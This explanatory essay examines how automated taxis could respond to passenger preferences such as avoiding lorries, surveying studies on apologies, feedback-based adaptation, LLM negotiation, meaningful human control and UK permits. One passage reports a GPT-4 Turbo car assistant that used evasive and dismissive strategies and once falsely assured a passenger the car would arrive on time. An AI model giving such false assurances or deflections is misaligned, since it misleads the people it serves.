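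The simulated user could care about the table, the cat, both or neither. One test used a user who cared only about the cat. In six of the eight starting settings for one room layout, the robot ran over the cat's tail every time before the apologies and never afterwards. It left the table out of place instead, which this user didn't mind. The taxi needs to make a similar switch, giving up some time to stay away from lorries.

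The results were worse for a user who minded about both the table and the cat. In the same layout, the robot apologised to this user 800 times, the maximum possible in the experiment, with 99% accuracy. It had learned no suitable way to avoid both harms, so it kept running over the cat and apologising. A taxi that apologised for overtaking each lorry and then overtook the next would be infuriating. The agent is at least designed to tell the user when it can't improve any further.

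In the other layout, the robot often kept the table in place by not finishing its task. Harland and colleagues consider it desirable for an agent to give up its task when the harm would be serious, but a taxi can't solve the lorry problem by not completing the trip. For the user who cared only about the cat, accuracy in this layout was 9%, possibly because the cat and the table were close together. A taxi would have similar trouble telling whether the lorry, the speed or the lane change had upset its passenger. The researchers suggest asking the user whether an apology is justified.

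The agent apologised only to a simulated user, whose displeasure it could detect perfectly, which no car can do with a passenger. Earlier studies cited by Harland and colleagues found that apologies can help repair trust in a robot, especially one that seems social and humanlike, so a recorded voice in a taxi may not have the same effect.

### Adjusting the driving to the passenger's reaction

A year later, Harland and colleagues proposed a more general method, which they did not test. The system starts with a default policy (a learned way of behaving) or one that suited the same user before. It observes the user's reaction, such as a facial expression or a sound, and estimates which objective caused it. Then it switches to another policy it has already learned, either going straight to the best match or moving towards it in small steps. Small steps may feel steadier, but they could expose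 the passenger to several more bad overtakes.

They suggest one way to calculate the change for each objective $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\hat{\zeta}\,(R_i^{observed}-R_i^{ideal})-\tau_i$$

Here $\hat{\zeta}$ is the user's reaction, and the part in brackets is the gap between what happened and what this user would ideally have wanted. The factor $\alpha_i$ sets how strongly the system responds, and $\tau_i$ is a threshold that a reaction must exceed.

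Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objective is to avoid time beside lorries. The taxi spent 8 seconds beside one, so the observed result is −8 and the ideal is 0. If the passenger's reaction is −1, $\alpha_i$ is 0.1 and the threshold $\tau_i$ is 0.3, the weight changes by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Adding this to the fleet's weight of 0.1 gives 0.6, above the earlier flip point of 0.5, so the taxi would stay behind the next lorry if waiting again added four minutes. A reaction of −0.2 would produce only 0.16, which is below the threshold, so the taxi would presumably leave the weight unchanged.

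This calculation can adjust only the objectives the system already has. If they include no term for lorries, the taxi could detect the passenger's terror correctly and still have nothing useful to change.

Harland and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness: the system can correct itself only after it has done something the user dislikes. Changing its behaviour then may not make up for the harm. The correction is also fitted to the previous situation, when the weather may have been worse. The researchers recommend predicting preferences as well as possible beforehand, so that the system rarely needs to correct itself. For a passenger who fears lorries, one question in the booking app could prevent even the first bad overtake.

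They also recommend explaining how the system decides what to change. If the taxi announces that it will now stay behind lorries, a passenger who was upset by a phone call can reject the change. Without the announcement, the passenger might sit behind a lorry for ten minutes without knowing why.

### Learning from ratings

People can also rate the driving directly, so the software doesn't have to interpret their faces. In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students each controlled a pedestrian in a simple video game and judged how an automated car behaved. The car's reward had separate terms for speed, closeness to its destination and smooth steering, each between 0 and 1.

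The researchers adapted the reward by raising each term to a power. For example, squaring a term worth 0.5 reduces it to 0.25, and taking its square root increases it to about 0.71. Increasing a term reinforced the car's current behaviour, while reducing it encouraged the car to try something else during training. With five possible ratings for each of three terms, the researchers prepared 125 versions of the car. They showed each participant the version that matched their feedback, without telling them that it had changed, and asked for new ratings. Participants judged the adapted driving more humanlike.

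This method responds to ratings of particular aspects of the driving, so it requires less inference than a method that relies only on a frightened facial expression. But it has no term for lorries either. Another limitation is that the participants rated the driving as pedestrians, and a car that makes pedestrians feel safe may not drive the way its passenger wants.

In *Comfort Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning with In-Situ Human Feedback*, Xiang and Guo (2022) used feedback that people gave during a ride to adapt how the car sped up and slowed down. They report that this improved comfort. Their method also tries to correct what they call "improper" expectations of the car. That makes sense when a passenger expects it to follow other vehicles dangerously closely, but in the lorry case it could mean trying to correct a passenger whose request was reasonable.

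### Sharing control and resolving disagreements

Giving the passenger some control could prevent the overtake, so nobody would have to explain or apologise for it. Some cars on sale already have what Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025) call "cooperative steering", in which the lane-centring system stays on while the driver steers within the lane. When they surveyed 1,260 owners of partially automated cars, Ford's and Nissan's systems worked this way, but Tesla's and General Motors' did not. With cooperative steering, a driver can edge away from a lorry without switching the system off.

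Steering is no use to a taxi passenger who can't drive or is too frightened to. The brake in Woide and colleagues' experiment is a better model, because it cancelled one overtake and left the car driving itself. A taxi could do the same with a "stay behind" button. The button would work best before the taxi leaves its lane, so the passenger needs some warning. In the experiment, the display showed each planned overtake when the car was 175 metres behind the slower vehicle. Cancelling halfway through is harder. When the simulated car couldn't complete an overtake, its fallback was to brake sharply and pull in behind the other vehicle, which could frighten the passenger even more.

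People in ordinary cars usually settle such disagreements by talking. *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 50 people, including eight professional cab drivers, that identified 157 conflicts between drivers and passengers. The subjects of conflict included speed, following distance and overtaking, and most conflicts came from different views of the risk. Passengers often tried to negotiate, while drivers gave way, refused or negotiated about equally often.

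The researchers then tested what a car should do when it won't give way. In virtual reality, 14 people were on their way to a bakery that would close two minutes before they arrived, but the car refused to exceed the speed limit. In one condition it refused in silence. In the others, a voice assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo used one of five strategies:

- Dominant: dismissing the passenger's wishes.
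- Evasive: making excuses or distracting the passenger.
- Transparent: asking why the trip was urgent and explaining the risks of handing over control.
- Motivating: stressing the dangers of speeding or the benefits of keeping to the limit.
- Social norms: appealing to the effect on friends and family.

Average frustration was 16.4 on a 21-point scale when the car refused in silence and 10.0 with the transparent strategy, so in this case an explanation was better than none. But 10 of the 14 participants still wanted to take control with the transparent strategy, compared with 13 after a silent refusal. As in the fog experiment, good information made the situation easier to accept but did not remove the objection.

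Participants rated the evasive strategy about as highly as the transparent one overall, perhaps because distractions such as music made the conflict less unpleasant. Music might also help a passenger through an unavoidable overtake, provided the taxi doesn't use it to hide what is about to happen.

Participants found the assistant more useful when it adapted to what they said than when it repeated its first answer. Adaptive conversations sometimes led to a solution that suited everyone, such as phoning the bakery. But in one, the assistant falsely assured the participant that the car would arrive on time. A taxi's assistant would make the same mistake if it promised "no more lorries" without passing the request to the planner, and the passenger would discover this when the taxi next overtook a lorry.

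With only 14 participants, the study can't reliably rank the five strategies. It also concerned a passenger who wanted the car to break the law, so the car had good reason to refuse. The passenger who fears lorries wants something safe and lawful, so the taxi can stay behind the lorry and doesn't need a strategy for dissuading them.

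## When the passenger's preference should not decide

A request to stay behind a lorry is easy to grant because doing so is safe and lawful, and other drivers can pass the taxi. But a passenger could also ask for things that endanger people, hold up traffic or upset a fellow passenger. Some requests may not be good for the passenger making them.

### Whose reasons should the car respond to?

Meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, whose critics feared that machines would kill people without anyone being responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility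 for it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares tracking to the way the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of the room.

According to *CARE-Drive* (2026), tracking applies even when people have no direct part in operating the vehicle, so it can cover a taxi passenger. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of reasons: moral (such as respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). The table applies them to the lorry.

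| Level | The passenger's reason | Did the overtake match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Obey the law and hurt nobody | Yes |
| Strategic | Arrive calm, even if late | It got them there, but not calm |
| Tactical | Stay behind lorries | No |
| Operational | Steer and brake smoothly | Yes |

For this passenger, the overtake fails the tracking condition at the strategic and tactical levels. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) explains why responding to some reasons isn't enough. It ranks reasons by how closely they influence the vehicle's behaviour, from steering right, through getting home, to the norms of a society. Its example is the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his immediate commands. But it was not designed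 to detect that he had stopped supervising it while still intending to arrive safely.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also observe that people who take a taxi usually plan only to reach a place at a certain time, and leave the details to the driver. Most passengers may therefore have no tactical reasons for the car to track. The passenger who fears lorries does have one, but she has no way to enter it in a taxi that accepts only a destination.

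People don't always mind when an automated car does something they didn't want or expect. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's driver-supervised software. In 4 of the 13 comments that described lane changes as safe, the car had not done what the user wanted or expected. One user doubted the car's choice of lane but was impressed when that lane turned out to be faster. However, all five comments about unsafe lane changes also involved a mismatch of this kind. These users could also take over whenever they liked.

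The tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons should win. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the framework leaves open which reasons of which people a system ought to track. What counts as a reason is also disputed. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that the system must track normative reasons, meaning considerations that actually count in favour of an action, whether or not they move anyone. A passenger's distress during a safe overtake still counts, even if the belief behind it is false, as with the weight on seconds beside the lorry.

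### Scoring a manoeuvre for several people

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tried to calculate how well a manoeuvre tracks several people's reasons at once. They simulated an automated car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a two-lane road where overtaking means breaking a lane rule. Each manoeuvre gets a score between 0 and 1 from a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist, and the total is

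$$S = B \times (w_1S_{policymaker} + w_2S_{driver} + w_3S_{cyclist}).$$

The policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car behind them for long. The weights $w$ given to these three people add up to 1. The balance factor $B$ is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 if any weight is 0, so completely ignoring one person gives a very poor score.

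With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With other weights, other manoeuvres scored highest. The balance factor doesn't help to choose between manoeuvres, because for any set of weights it multiplies all their scores by the same number. Someone still has to decide how much each person counts. The equal-weights result is also odd, because the highest-scoring overtake left the cyclist the least room. This suggests that the formulas need more work before anyone uses them on a road.

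The formula for the driver assumes an impatient one, since the score falls the longer the car follows the cyclist. An occupant who dreads overtaking would need a different formula. Even then, staying close behind would bother the cyclist. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025), a related paper, sets the cyclist's tolerance for a car less than 8 metres away at five seconds. Dropping further back would suit both the cyclist and the anxious occupant but would inconvenience any drivers behind.

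### What 18 experts said about comfort

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked experts what should guide such decisions. They contacted 35 people through their own networks and referrals and interviewed 18, of whom 12 were academics and 6 worked in industry. The experts first answered open questions about what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger had an important meeting, double yellow lines prohibited overtaking, and the opposite lane was empty.

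The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 kinds. The experts consistently put safety first and often mentioned comfort and efficiency, usually alongside safety. They treated the law as more flexible, and several said the car should cross the lines to pass the cyclist. Only the legal specialist said it should stay behind.

Several experts gave advice about comfort. One warned that harsh braking can feel like a loss of control. Another said smooth merging also helps other road users, because sudden movements startle them. A third wanted the car's route and driving style, including whether it overtakes, to suit the individual passenger.

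One expert also argued that passengers who feel anxious or uncertain may override the system or switch it off, which can be dangerous. If so, comfort is partly a safety matter, and developers can't treat it as a luxury to add later. This is one person's judgement, and the study didn't measure how often people override the system. But the Japanese overtaking experiment supports it, since drivers took over in about a fifth of the overtakes even though the system needed no help. Stampf and Rukzio (2023) explain in *Addressing Passenger-Vehicle Conflicts* that suddenly taking control is dangerous because people who haven't been driving are less aware of the traffic and so may drive badly.

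The argument is weaker for the taxi because its passenger can't take over. A company that cared about comfort only to prevent overrides would have little reason to make that passenger comfortable.

### Driving far below the speed of traffic

Suppose the passenger asks the taxi to drive at 50 km/h on a motorway where lorries travel at 80 and cars at 120. Agreeing has some merit, because the taxi would have more time to react to anything ahead and the passenger would be the one to arrive late. Many people would say that the passenger was entitled to take the risk if it were theirs alone.

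But other drivers share the risk. A car doing 120 km/h closes a 100-metre gap to the slow taxi, which is doing 50, in about five seconds. If the taxi follows a lorry at 80, closing the same gap takes about nine. Researchers dispute how much slow driving raises the number of crashes. David Solomon's 1964 study of American highways found that vehicles well below the average speed crashed more often, but critics replied that many of them were slowing down to turn. Later Australian studies of vehicles travelling freely did not find the same pattern. Still, one of the 18 experts thought cars should match the speed of the traffic around them, even where that differs from the posted limit.

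The request would also backfire for someone who fears lorries. At 50 km/h, the taxi would never catch up with a lorry, but every lorry on the road would come up behind it and pass. The passenger would spend far more time beside lorries than if the taxi overtook one.

A limit on how far the taxi may fall below the speed of traffic should therefore be a hard constraint that no passenger can loosen. To ease the passenger's fear, the taxi could still stay in the slow lane at the speed of the lorries, with a long gap ahead, or the app could offer a quieter road before the trip starts.

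### Hesitating at a junction

Suppose the taxi has to turn across oncoming traffic, and the passenger wants it to wait until no car is in sight. Waiting endangers nobody directly, but it may hold up the people behind. If the taxi waits an extra minute with five cars behind it, their drivers lose five minutes in total. On the motorway, by contrast, drivers who don't want to follow the taxi can usually pass it.

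Hesitant human drivers hold up queues every day, and the people behind them put up with it. They don't know whether the driver is a learner, elderly or frightened, and most would probably accept a minute's delay to spare someone a panic attack. There seems to be no good reason to be less patient when the frightened person is a passenger in an automated taxi.

The drivers in the queue have no say, and a fleet could repeat the delay at thousands of junctions. One of the experts warned that unnecessary stops and excessive yielding disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers, and another said that prolonged hesitation can increase risk as the traffic changes. Stampf and Rukzio note that maximising passengers' comfort may slow traffic overall. They ask whether a car should reject requests that wilfully disadvantage other road users, and what kind of refusal a person would accept. A frightened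 passenger isn't acting wilfully, but still delays other drivers just as much.

How long the taxi waits should depend on how many people are waiting behind it. It can wait as long as the passenger likes if nobody is there. With a queue, it could let a few ordinary gaps in traffic pass, then tell the passenger it is about to move and take the next safe gap. In Rakow and colleagues' value-aligned operational design domains, the driver sets how much delay to tolerate, but a passenger can't reasonably set that limit for strangers. Choosing a route with traffic lights at the difficult turns would avoid most of the conflict.

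### Two passengers who want different things

If two people share the taxi, the company can't give each of them their own choice. In the earlier lorry example, staying behind delays each passenger by 4 minutes, and overtaking is as bad for each as a delay of $8b$ minutes, where $b$ is that passenger's weight. Suppose one has a $b$ of 1 and the other a $b$ of 0.1. Overtaking is then equivalent to a total delay of 8.8 minutes, and staying behind causes a total delay of 8, so the taxi should stay behind. If a third passenger with a $b$ of 0.1 gets in, the totals become 9.6 and 12, and the taxi should overtake, even though the first passenger is as frightened as before.

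As with the fleet's totals, the sum also treats everyone's minutes as equal, even if the second passenger is about to miss a flight.

A simpler rule is to let the person who booked the ride decide. They pay for it, the company has one instruction to follow, and anyone can check later whether the car followed it. This works for a person travelling alone, and often for a family. But it allows someone in a hurry to impose a frightening ride on a partner, or on an elderly parent who doesn't like to complain.

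The opposite rule would let any frightened passenger veto overtaking. It would protect the person with the most to lose in the moment, who can't get out of the car. But an unlimited veto would let one passenger make another miss a flight, and a passenger who is merely in no hurry could use it too.

When passengers know each other, the best solution is probably to let them talk and give the taxi one answer, because they know their own circumstances best. If they give no answer, the taxi should stay behind the lorry by default, up to an agreed delay. This is harder for strangers in a shared taxi, because one of them would have to reveal a phobia to the other. The company could avoid this by asking each passenger privately when they book, and by not pairing someone who fears lorries with someone who has a plane to catch.

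### An anxious passenger who avoids lorries

The passenger's wish to stay behind lorries may conflict with their own interests. In exposure therapy, someone with a phobia faces what they fear in planned steps, staying with it long enough to learn that the feared outcome doesn't happen or that they can bear the fear. Avoidance brings immediate relief, which makes the person more likely to avoid the situation again, and it prevents them from learning what would have happened.

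The evidence for exposure is good. In 2008 Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues combined the results of 33 randomised trials of psychological treatments for specific phobias. Exposure helped much more than no treatment, and more than other therapies. Facing the real object or situation worked better than imagined or virtual exposure at the end of treatment, though not at later follow-ups.

A taxi that always stays behind lorries could therefore help to maintain a phobia. The tracking condition can even support overriding the request, because the passenger's immediate wish to avoid this lorry may conflict with a more distant reason, the wish to be free of the fear.

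But the people in those trials had agreed to treatment, and someone prepared them and set the pace. An unexpected overtake has none of these safeguards and lasts eight seconds, so it may end while the fear is still at its peak. The passenger may learn only that taxis do frightening things without warning. The company also can't tell a phobia from the after-effects of a crash, and the two may need different treatment. Because it earns more from shorter trips, it has a conflict of interest in deciding that overtaking is good for its customers.

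For someone who has refused to travel on motorways for years, following a lorry at a distance instead of overtaking it may be a large step forward. Many therapists try to remove such precautions because they can stop people from learning that the situation is safe, but others allow them early on to make exposure bearable.

A car therefore should not be used to treat a passenger's anxiety without their consent. With consent it could help, because it can repeat the same manoeuvre more reliably than a human driver. A passenger and their therapist might plan a series of rides that starts with overtaking one slow lorry on a quiet road, and the passenger would have the right to stop at any point. Otherwise the company should do what the passenger asks, and make the setting easy to change if they want to try overtaking.

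### What the rules require

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created a permit scheme for automated passenger services. A company can face civil sanctions for breaching certain permit conditions or for misleading passengers into thinking a permit covers its service. Before granting a permit, the minister must consider whether doing so will improve understanding of how to design these services for older and disabled passengers. The detailed regulations take effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

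The application form covers safety, incident management, safeguarding and accessibility, according to *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* by DVSA, the government agency that assesses applications. The form has no heading for comfort. *New scheme to fast track AV trials in 2026*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, adds that applicants must explain how they will handle complaints. *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that permit conditions can cover routes and accessibility. A condition about anxious passengers therefore seems possible, but the scheme doesn't appear to require one.

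Local licensing authorities and an accessibility panel that the government is setting up could also influence how companies treat such passengers. A taxi-like service needs the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it may operate, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). Before consenting, an authority could ask what a frightened passenger can do during a ride. The accessibility panel, described in the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme government response*, will help produce guidance, but the guidance will not be legally binding.

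Elsewhere, the rules mostly cover stopping the car and reaching the operator. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires a way for occupants to request a stop. Since 2020, the California Public Utilities Commission has required driverless taxi companies to have a passenger safety plan that covers how riders can contact the company during a trip and how it responds to their reports. These rules would help a passenger having a panic attack, but they don't limit how frightening a safe and lawful manoeuvre may be.

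### Who answers for a distressing but lawful ride?

A passenger who wanted compensation for the overtake would probably get nothing in Britain. The special insurance rules for automated vehicles apply to accidents that cause death, injury or property damage, and there was no accident. English negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for fear or distress alone. It can compensate them for a recognised psychiatric illness, but the passenger would also have to show that the company had been careless, which is difficult when the car passed the lorry safely.

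The passenger would have a stronger case if the car had overtaken despite a "calm" setting that ruled it out, because they could complain of a broken contract without proving an illness.

Disability law may also entitle some passengers to have their preference followed. Under the Equality Act 2010, companies that serve the public must make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, and a mental impairment counts as a disability if it has a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities. A severe driving phobia might meet that test, but a mild dislike of overtaking would not. For a passenger with such a phobia, staying behind lorries might be a reasonable adjustment, especially if the planner already had that option.

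Moral responsibility is easier to assign. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio criticise manufacturers who know their system's limits but use terms and conditions to shift responsibility for accidents onto the driver. A taxi company could try something similar by having passengers accept "ordinary motorway manoeuvres" when they book. But the tracing condition requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. A passenger who has never seen the cost function can't meet that condition, but the developers who chose its weights and the managers who receive complaints about it can.
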